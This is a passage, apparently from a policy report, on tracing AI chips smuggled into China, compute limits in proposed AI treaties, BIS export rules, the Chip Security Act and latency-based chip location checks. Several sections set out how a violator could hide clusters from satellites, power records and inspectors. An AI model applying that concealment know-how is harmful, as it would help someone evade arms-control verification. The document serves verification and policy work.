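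Resale makes this worse because an auditor needs documents from every owner. Suppose each party has an 80% chance of still having its invoice. The records would be complete for 64% of chains with two sales, but only 33% of chains with five. According to the disputed filings described earlier, the servers that Moonshot AI rents passed through at least two companies inside China alone.

When a repair shop dismantles a server and moves a board to another chassis, the number on the outside no longer identifies the chips inside, so an inspector has to open the machine to read the board's own number.

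Memories also fade, so a warehouse worker who relabelled pallets in 2024 is unlikely to remember in 2030 which ones held H100s. Some of the people who know most, including the former general manager of Super Micro's Taiwan office and the man who ran Flying Tiger, are at large. US prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, so they will gradually lose the power to obtain guilty pleas about the earliest shipments. Once that limit has passed, however, some participants may talk more freely.

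### How long the evidence takes to appear

New evidence also keeps arriving. The next table shows how long six cases took to become public. The Hao Global figures rest on a guilty plea. In the Super Micro case, one defendant has pleaded guilty, but not to a specific number of servers. The figures in the other four cases rest on charges that no court has yet upheld.

| Case | Alleged purchases or shipments | Became public | Months since first | Months since last |
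|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 2023–July 2024 | August 2025 | 24 | 13 |
| Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 | 7 |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024–January 2025 | November 2025 | 13 | 10 |
| Super Micro ($510 million of servers) | April–May 2025 | March 2026 | 11 | 10 |
| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | October 2026 | At least 33 | At least 21 |
| Aperia (917 servers) | May 2024–February 2025 | November 2026 | 30 | 21 |

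The median delay is about 19 months from the first transaction and a year from the last. For Aperia, the dates refer to the first published count of servers. The arrests became public in February 2025, almost as soon as the alleged fraud ended, but they would have been of little use to an auditor for another 21 months.

The true delays are probably longer, because the six cases in the table are the ones that investigators found quickly. Large-scale smuggling only began around 2024, so a case that takes five years to surface can't be in the table yet.

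Delays in cases becoming public matter more when smuggling is growing, because most of the smuggled chips arrived recently. If the smuggled stock doubles every year, two-thirds of it will have arrived in the last 19 months, too recently for the typical case to have become public. By Epoch AI's median estimates, about three-quarters of the smuggling in 2024 and 2025 happened in 2025.

Without Megaspeed and Super Micro, Epoch AI's list of diversions comes to less than 30,000 H100e. Bloomberg's report on Megaspeed in December 2025 would have raised the total to about 140,000, and the Super Micro indictment three months later would have raised it to 282,000. The known total grew about tenfold in four months, though every shipment on the list dated from 2025 or earlier. A baseline inventory compiled in November 2025 would have missed about 90% of that total.

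Governments often learn of smuggling before the public does. Epoch AI notes a long gap between a BIS hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, and Malaysia's police inquiry went unannounced for 19 months. An auditor with access to police and export-control files might learn of a case a year or more before one who relies on court announcements. But police may refuse to share those files while a trial is pending, and Liaw's trial is due to start in May 2027.

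Some late evidence doesn't depend on police. In September 2026, C4ADS produced results by searching Chinese government records, and Juniewicz did so by comparing trade statistics. Trade statistics remain available after companies close, so researchers can return to them repeatedly. But they show a quantity or a value, not which machines moved, so they are better for correcting a country's total than for finding its chips.

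Megaspeed's leaked internal records were detailed enough to match an order with customs entries, but they didn't show where the hardware was. Guilty pleas can provide that location for individual shipments, as Hsu's did for 1,776 chips.

The best time to compile a history of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is probably between mid-2027 and the end of 2029. By then, most cases that take a typical time to surface will be public and the Super Micro trial should have produced testimony, while many of the original invoices will still exist. From 2030 on, an auditor would increasingly have to rely on court files, trade statistics and whatever records the largest manufacturers chose to keep.

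*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* listed tracking existing chips among the tasks governments need to start early, and suggested following resales of H100s throughout 2025. It is too late to track those sales as they happen, but the records can still be preserved. If BIS asked the server makers for their serial-number lists and delivery notes from 2023 to 2025, the companies could not destroy those records when the five-year retention period ended.

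## How large a hidden stock would matter, and whether it could be found

Even if companies kept every invoice, auditors would fail to locate some smuggled chips. How much that matters depends on how many chips someone would need to break an agreement. Existing proposals differ on that number by a factor of about a thousand.

### From chips to training runs

Several proposals cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. An H100 spends much of a training run waiting for data, so a realistic average is 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s working together would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and 2,500 would perform 10^24 in about 12 days.

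*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 16-chip threshold, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors' approval above 10^22. The ban would rule out a training run as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the permitted amount. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found three others that name a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets it at 10^25, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10^27.

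The next table shows how many H100s would have to run for a whole year to reach each limit, and compares this with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The power column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

| Operations | Where the limit comes from | H100s needed for a one-year run | Share of the smuggling estimate | Power |
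|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | The draft treaty | 80 | 0.01% | 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 800 | 0.1% | 1.1 MW |
| 10^26 | For comparison | 7,900 | 1.2% | 11 MW |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 79,000 | 12% | 111 MW |

One smuggled chip in eight would be enough to break the loosest limit, and one in 8,000 would be enough for the strictest.

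The draft treaty gives shorter training times because its calculations assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's maximum speed, which is 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, 32 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a year. Sixteen H100s, the most that could stay unmonitored, would take two years, or nearly five at the slower rate.

The treaty also caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. Sixteen chips could exceed that cap in six months at the slower rate and in about ten weeks at the faster one, so someone could break this rule without owning a cluster large enough to require declaration.

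Even the small smuggling cases would matter under limits this low. The 480 chips that probably made up Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo could perform 10^24 operations in two months. The 74 servers in the Keelung case could do the same in about 20 days, if the charges are accurate and each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. Janford's 400 older A100s would need about eight months.

### The margin an agreement could allow

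Other researchers have worked with much higher thresholds. Baker assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, or roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and suggests that the threshold could be as high as hundreds of thousands. It leaves out smaller projects because checking them could mean intruding into small clusters and even consumer hardware. Small violations are also hard to tell from statistical noise when inspections rely on random samples.

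Smuggled chips can't be allowed to fill the whole limit, because a violator could also use declared chips without reporting it. If the limit were 10,000 chips, a violator might combine 6,000 undeclared chips with unreported time on 6,000 declared ones and pass both checks. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit for each check to prevent this, which would leave room for about 5,000 undeclared chips. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips span about 1.3 million H100e, or 260 times that allowance.

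The comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because China would presumably declare many of its smuggled chips. Auditors would then compare the declaration with their own estimate. But suppose China had 1.79 million H100e, the total implied by Epoch AI's median, and declared only 1.42 million, the total at the low end of Epoch's range. It would be hiding 370,000 H100e while declaring a number auditors had already accepted as possible. Working together, those chips could reach 10^26 operations in eight days and 10^27 in eleven weeks.

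Nuclear agreements have also allowed for limits on detection. Baker mentions reports that Yugoslavia and South Korea diverted tiny amounts of nuclear material from inspected facilities, far less than the inspections aimed to detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. But unlike a bomb, which needs a minimum amount of material, a training run has no strict minimum number of chips, since half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time.

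The tolerable margin also shrinks as training methods improve. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that pace, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 4 × 10^24, and training it in a year would take about 290 H100s instead of 7,900. The treaty would therefore restrict research on training methods as well. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing.

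### What a large site gives away

At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s in one place would draw about 140 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure at about 150 megawatts, of which the chips use about 70. A site that size needs a substation, large power lines and extensive cooling equipment. Much of this equipment is visible in satellite images.

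Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e by their rougher conversion. A cluster of that size could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

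The 10-megawatt limit comes from one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and may be able to find smaller sites, but four misses are too few to show where their limit would be.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Steady power use day and night distinguishes data centres from most offices and shops, but not from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. A server room with 300 H100s would draw about 0.4 megawatts and hardly stand out. *Verification methods for international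 AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also warns that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

The site needed for a one-year run of 10^26 operations would draw about 11 megawatts, just above the satellite limit. A violator willing to wait two years could use half as many chips and stay below the limit. Using Blackwell chips would also reduce the power needed, because they do more arithmetic for each unit of electricity. If a B200 and its share of the other equipment drew 2 kilowatts, Blackwells equivalent to 7,900 H100s would need about 6 megawatts.

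These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Wasil and colleagues suggest a government could build a data centre inside a power plant, or put it underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

Putting the chips on the seabed is possible but unattractive. Teague and colleagues think satellites probably couldn't detect the heat except in shallow, calm water, and undersea cables can easily carry enough power. But only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suitable for power cables, and analysts can track them during construction. Technicians also couldn't reach the machines to repair them. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely.

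Koopmanschap and Barten also use ownership data to estimate the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. This estimate assumes that the owners in the data still have their chips, so it isn't a firm upper limit.

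### Looking for small clusters

Finding clusters of a few hundred chips depends largely on whether the host government wants to find them. Because China allows the trade, many owners have had little reason to hide smuggled chips from Chinese officials. Beijing could order companies to register their chips, check the registrations against tax and electricity records, and send inspectors to the sites. Foreign inspectors could do this only if the agreement gave them the power.

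Under the draft treaty, governments would find clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, which seems to conflict with the treaty's 120-day deadline for every covered cluster.

The plan relies heavily on sales records from the previous few years. It assumes that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. That may well be true of the first sale, but a smuggled chip's records could lead to a shell company that closed years ago. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for sudden surges in imports of AI hardware. This might have drawn attention to Megaspeed's purchases in Malaysia, but it would miss boards that entered China as "adapters".

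Resale and repair shops may provide better leads. A repair shop that records serial numbers would have fairly recent evidence of which chips still work and who has them. Investigators could also pose as buyers, although the draft treaty recommends this only within a country's own borders. The treaty would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and would ban the sale of its parts without permission. Otherwise a company could write off a damaged server and have it repaired in secret.

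Tips have already exposed some smuggling, including at the New Jersey warehouse and in Singapore, and rewards might produce more. Wasil and colleagues describe a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 three informants exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch and earned $83 million. A government running a secret project could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

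Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Dozens of electricians, technicians and suppliers might notice something odd about a site with 100,000 chips, but two or three people could run a room with 80. Secret projects also need researchers. The draft treaty estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced work, so investigators could look for experts who have disappeared from public view. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking compliance, including a group of methods for finding covert projects.

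The right to inspect any suspicious building is useful only if someone knows which building to suspect, and intelligence agencies have mattered more than inspectors in finding secret nuclear sites. Baker lists four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had unusually broad powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

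An amnesty might bring in chips that no search would find. The closest proposal is the draft treaty's compensation scheme. Governments would buy chips, paying less for broken ones, or owners would keep them in a monitored data centre and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity. At the late-2025 price of about $18,000 per H100e, buying all 660,000 would cost about $12 billion. Many would now be worth less, and most owners would probably prefer to keep using theirs.

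Payment alone might not persuade Chinese companies to register smuggled servers, because the serial numbers would be evidence against their suppliers in the United States, Singapore or Taiwan. American prosecutors could promise not to use the registrations, but Congress might object to rewarding people who broke the law. Auditors would benefit greatly, because each serial number would also let them remove a chip from the country where the sales records wrongly place it. An amnesty would reveal little about a secret government project, because its managers wouldn't want to register anything.

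### Could scattered chips be put to use?

One argument for accepting a margin is that smuggled chips are hard to combine. If each company had 250 chips, in line with the orders one seller described, a project would need the chips of about 32 companies to reach 10^26 operations in a year. It would also need a fast network to connect them. Teague and colleagues describe a design for 8,192 chips that uses 292 large switches and places most of the equipment close together because the cables work only over short distances.

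Large clusters also need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Older chips that Nvidia won't service would probably fail more often. But a cluster of 80 H100s would stop only about once a month, so poor maintenance wouldn't prevent anyone from breaking the strictest limit.

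Many of the smuggled chips may already be in large clusters, since the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases dominate Epoch AI's list and buyers of that size could have built them. Chinese companies bought smuggled chips to use them, so many are presumably in working data centres with the necessary switches and technicians. A government could also take over existing clusters or buy more chips. At $25,000 to $50,000 each, 7,900 H100s would cost $200 million to $400 million, which a large state could afford.

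A project could also leave the chips where they are and connect several sites over long distances. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. A site of that size would draw about 7 megawatts, which is below the limit for satellite detection. Two of them could reach 10^26 operations in under ten months if the connection didn't slow them down, and four could do it in the same time at half the efficiency. The paper recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, but tracking new chips wouldn't recover the ones already diverted.

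Age will reduce the hidden stock only slowly. If 20% of the smuggled chips failed each year, about 340,000 of the 660,000 H100e would still work at the end of 2028, more than four times as many as a one-year run of 10^27 operations needs. By then they would be perhaps 0.1% of the world's stock and far behind the newest hardware, so an agreement meant only to monitor the leading projects may have good reason not to worry about them.

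The draft treaty rejects this argument because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That is a good point for this agreement, because if every declared project stopped advancing, old chips would no longer fall behind, and a secret project could catch up using hardware that would be far too slow to compete in a race.

A limit of 10^27 operations looks enforceable even with a large error in the baseline, since a violator would need a site of about 110 megawatts or many smaller ones working together. Under a limit of 10^26, several medium-sized sites could escape notice, and inspectors would need tips or help from the host government. Under a limit of 10^24, corrected shipment records could never rule out a violation, because a violator would need only 80 chips, which fit in ten servers.

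The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24 because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Negotiators could choose a higher limit that is easier to verify, but it may be too high to prevent such a system.

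## Rules and devices meant to keep new chips traceable

If sales keep growing, an auditor in 2028 will depend mostly on records of chips made after 2025. In November 2026 the US government and Nvidia announced measures that could improve those records, while Congress considered a bill that would go further. None of these measures would find a chip already smuggled into China, but some could confirm that older chips are still at the locations listed in sales records.

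### Licences for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. This interim final rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A shipment is exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter reports it. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

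An application for a US export licence normally names the buyer, end user and intended use, and gives the quantity and value. For non-American buyers in the five countries, an auditor could therefore check with one office who was supposed to receive how many chips. The rule also covers servers that never pass through the United States. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian company used to leave no US export record, but now needs a licence.

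A licence permits a shipment but doesn't show that it took place. An auditor who counted licences as deliveries in August 2026 would have overstated ByteDance's and Tencent's H200 purchases about tenfold.

The rule may help most with resales. It requires a licence for transfers within each of the five countries, and US export law defines such a transfer as a change of end user or end use. If one Malaysian company sells a server to another, BIS should now receive an application, even if the server reached Malaysia in 2024. Previously, only the two companies had to know about the sale. An owner can still move a server between its own buildings without a licence, so the address on file may be out of date.

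Exempt shipments could be harder to follow, and American cloud companies are among the largest buyers of AI chips. The exporters' reports will help an auditor much more if they include serial numbers and delivery addresses rather than only totals. The exemption might also attract shell buyers. Hao Global, an American company, lied to Lenovo about its customers.

Chips can also move without the new licences. A sale to a supposed user inside the United States doesn't need one, and a smuggler who declares servers as "adapters" won't apply for one. Taiwan, Japan and Canada all appear on alleged smuggling routes, but none is among the five countries. Qualifying shipments already on their way also had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

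The licence files also don't show how many chips a country had before the rule took effect. Suppose an auditor knows only that Malaysia had between 200,000 and 350,000 AI chips at that point. If the files show that another 100,000 arrived in 2027, the auditor can only put the new total between 300,000 and 450,000.

Licensing records could have started earlier, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide from 15 May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and has now formally repealed it. Shipments to Malaysia in the 18 months after May 2025, including Megaspeed's 17,544 GB300s, therefore needed no such licence unless another restriction applied to the buyer.

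### Chips rented to Chinese companies

The rule's second part now requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, or 94 servers, but only about 300 B200s.

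That limit is low for commercial cloud computing but high compared with some of the proposed AI agreements. In a year, 750 H100s could perform almost 10^25 operations, nearly ten times what the strictest draft treaty would allow for one model. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if they share work over a network as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, and no operator would need a licence if it had no other such customers.

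This part of the rule also applies to chips already installed. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS could learn from their applications about chips delivered in 2024 or 2025 and not resold since. Megaspeed's deal with Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, looks like the kind of arrangement BIS has in mind.

Some operators may not apply. The stated penalty is that they could "face future export restrictions", which won't worry a company that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so some operators may dispute those claims instead of applying.

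Even complete applications would leave out some rented chips. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users, are exempt. The same chips can train AI models, and an outsider would have trouble noticing this change of use, though it may require a licence. The rule does not cover rentals inside the United States because no chip is exported. A bill announced in June 2026 would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using their data centres to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

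These omissions matter for a count of the computing power that Chinese companies use, but much less for a count by location.

Buying chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required a licence before November, and Jeffrey Kessler told the July hearing that companies without one should report themselves. These reports would give BIS a fairly reliable record of chips the companies already owned abroad, but few companies are likely to report themselves if they risk a penalty or losing the hardware.

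### Who would check the paperwork

A licence file is more reliable if somebody visits the buyer, but BIS has few people to do this. CNAS counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. If each made two site visits a week for 45 weeks a year, and a quarter of the visits concerned AI chips, they would make 135 AI chip visits a year. That might be enough for the largest data centres in the region, but not for every reseller and rented server room, and the officers would have little time to return unannounced. The staged inspections in the Super Micro case show why a single arranged visit isn't enough.

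In August 2025, The Nation Thailand published a report citing unnamed sources who said that the United States was embedding trackers in AI chip shipments. A tracker can show where a box went even if all its paperwork is false. But officials have to choose the shipment beforehand, and the tracker stops being useful once somebody finds it or separates it from the chips.

Host governments could do far more checking than the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions or tighter export rules. The threat may persuade some governments to share customs data or inspect data centres themselves.

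In Singapore's first response, two ministries said they were studying the rule and asking American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They also said the country does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. The ministries promised to act against companies that break Singapore's own laws, but did not promise to enforce the American rule.

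In Thailand, an industry source told The Nation Thailand that data centres would need to find out who owns their customers and whether those customers pass computing power on to others. This would raise costs but also create customer records that many operators may not have kept before. The newspaper reports that analysts think some corporate customers may turn to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could benefit from the exemption. If they did, an auditor would have fewer, larger companies to check, but more of the region's chips would be recorded in exporters' reports instead of licence files.

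Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

The rule may still change. Commerce issued it without first asking for comments (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond. Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to include the rental limit and how linked sites count towards it.

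### The Chip Security Act

Licences record where a chip is supposed to go. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require evidence that the chip had stayed there. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

Under that version, the Commerce Department would require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The term could cover software, hardware and visits by auditors. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists three methods. Commerce could choose any of them, and the choice would matter a lot to an auditor.

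| Method | What it would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Machines seen at an address on a certain day | The owner may know the date and prepare for it |
| Company attestation | The owner's statement that the chips are still there | It rests on the owner's word |
| Location signal | A limit on each chip's distance from a known point | A chip that is switched off or offline sends nothing |

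*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training and says the post isn't deeply researched, but it quotes the bill at length and the objection is sound.

Commerce would have a year after enactment to introduce the first mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanism might not be required until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030.

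A year's delay matters a good deal when sales are growing quickly. At the growth rate projected earlier, the world's stock would reach roughly 150 million H100e by the end of 2027, so about 40% of the capacity existing a year later would predate the basic requirement. The requirement would apply to some of those chips if their owners later exported or resold them, but it might never apply to a chip that stayed with its first foreign owner.

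Two less prominent provisions could be particularly useful for a later count. Commerce would have to require a report to BIS whenever there were signs of tampering, or whenever a mechanism still couldn't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip hadn't been illegally diverted. A report of a missing chip could reach BIS long before a typical smuggling case becomes public, while the seller still had its invoices and the warehouse staff remembered the shipment.

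The other provision, section 6(c), would let Commerce record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. The record would nearly be a baseline inventory of American chips abroad, at least for those sold after it began. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. A compulsory record would probably help an auditor more than shortening the other deadlines by a few months.

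### Its chances in the defence bill

Supporters hoped to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which nearly always becomes law. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

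On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, calls this a significant endorsement. Scott's support improved the chip bill's prospects, but did not settle whether it would be in the defense bill's final text, which negotiators were expected to release that month, or whether its March wording would survive.

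The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

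Foster's account is his own memory of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible, because Nvidia already sells some of the necessary technology and now says it will use software to verify locations. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had earlier told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already had much of what was needed built in, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

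The association could also be partly right, since whether locating chips is feasible depends on the chipmaker and the owner. Nvidia may be able to locate chips whose owners cooperate, but smaller chipmakers lack the technology, and nobody has shown that it can withstand a determined smuggler.

### Timing a chip's reply

The location signal relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. It doesn't need GPS, which works poorly indoors and is fairly easy to fake.

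A computer at a known location, called a landmark, runs the identity check described earlier over a network and measures how long the chip takes to return the signed number. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the message travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 km of the landmark. The greatest possible distance in kilometres is 100 times the round trip in milliseconds.

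Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds, and so a reply in 5 milliseconds rules out all of China. A smuggler couldn't get around this by relaying the messages through Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen, because the extra journey would add at least 25 milliseconds.

Delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Usually indirect cable routes, network equipment and signing the number all add time. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, it adds 1,000 km to the limit. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may just be due to a bad connection. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, which includes much of southern China.

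The method is better at ruling out China than at identifying which Southeast Asian country a chip is in. A 5-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore places the chip within 500 km, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. More landmarks can narrow the area. For example, a 2-millisecond reply to Kuala Lumpur would rule out Singapore, about 300 km away, but not all of Sumatra.

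Near China's borders, even a fast reply may not prove that a chip is outside the mainland. Parts of northern Thailand are only about 200 km from Yunnan, and Hong Kong borders Shenzhen. Reply times would do little to show whether the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had crossed into the mainland, and chips in crates couldn't reply at all.

A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, in storage, disconnected for security, or in China. A reply also doesn't show who is using the chip, or whether the owner has others that aren't on the list. If somebody extracts a chip's secret key, another device near the landmark can answer for it. Each reply applies to only one moment, and a server can be in another country a day later, so an auditor would want a series of dated replies.

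Even with these weaknesses, the method could make a count much more precise. Suppose sales records show 100,000 chips in Malaysia and 96,000 of them reply from nearby. The auditor then has 4,000 serial numbers left to trace. If the keys are secure, at most 4,000 of these chips can have been diverted to China, whereas with invoices alone, any of the 100,000 could have been.

### What Nvidia offers

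Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is free, open-source software that helps data-centre operators monitor their chips. It can check a chip's integrity cryptographically and assess its location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that requires all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery,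 Martin reports.

Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) describes the tool as a way to verify chips' identity and location for BIS audits. A later auditor would also need past results, which would be useful only if Nvidia or the operators had kept them with the serial numbers and the times of the replies. Because Nvidia would be checking its own customers, an outside auditor might reasonably want to run some of the landmarks.

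Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported, and about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The requirement should raise the number of monitored chips, but it doesn't cover universities, government laboratories or ordinary companies that run their own servers. Shell buyers often pose as such companies.

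Because Fleet Intelligence is software, owners can in principle install it on suitable chips they already have. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no starting date and hasn't said whether neoclouds must cover their older equipment. It also cautions that the tool is neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote off switch. A company in China with smuggled servers can choose not to install it.

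Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. A smuggled chip that failed the check would be much less useful, even if nobody knew where it was. But the requirement would probably work best on chips designed for it, and owners of existing smuggled chips would have a strong reason to refuse an update.

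Covering older equipment would still help an auditor narrow down which chips were smuggled before 2026. If Megaspeed had to run the software on all the chips it imported from 2023 to 2025, the software could identify those still in Southeast Asia within days of their being switched on. The auditor could then trace the serial numbers of chips that sent no response through freight records and bank transfers, preferably before the sellers' five-year duty to keep their files begins to expire in 2028.
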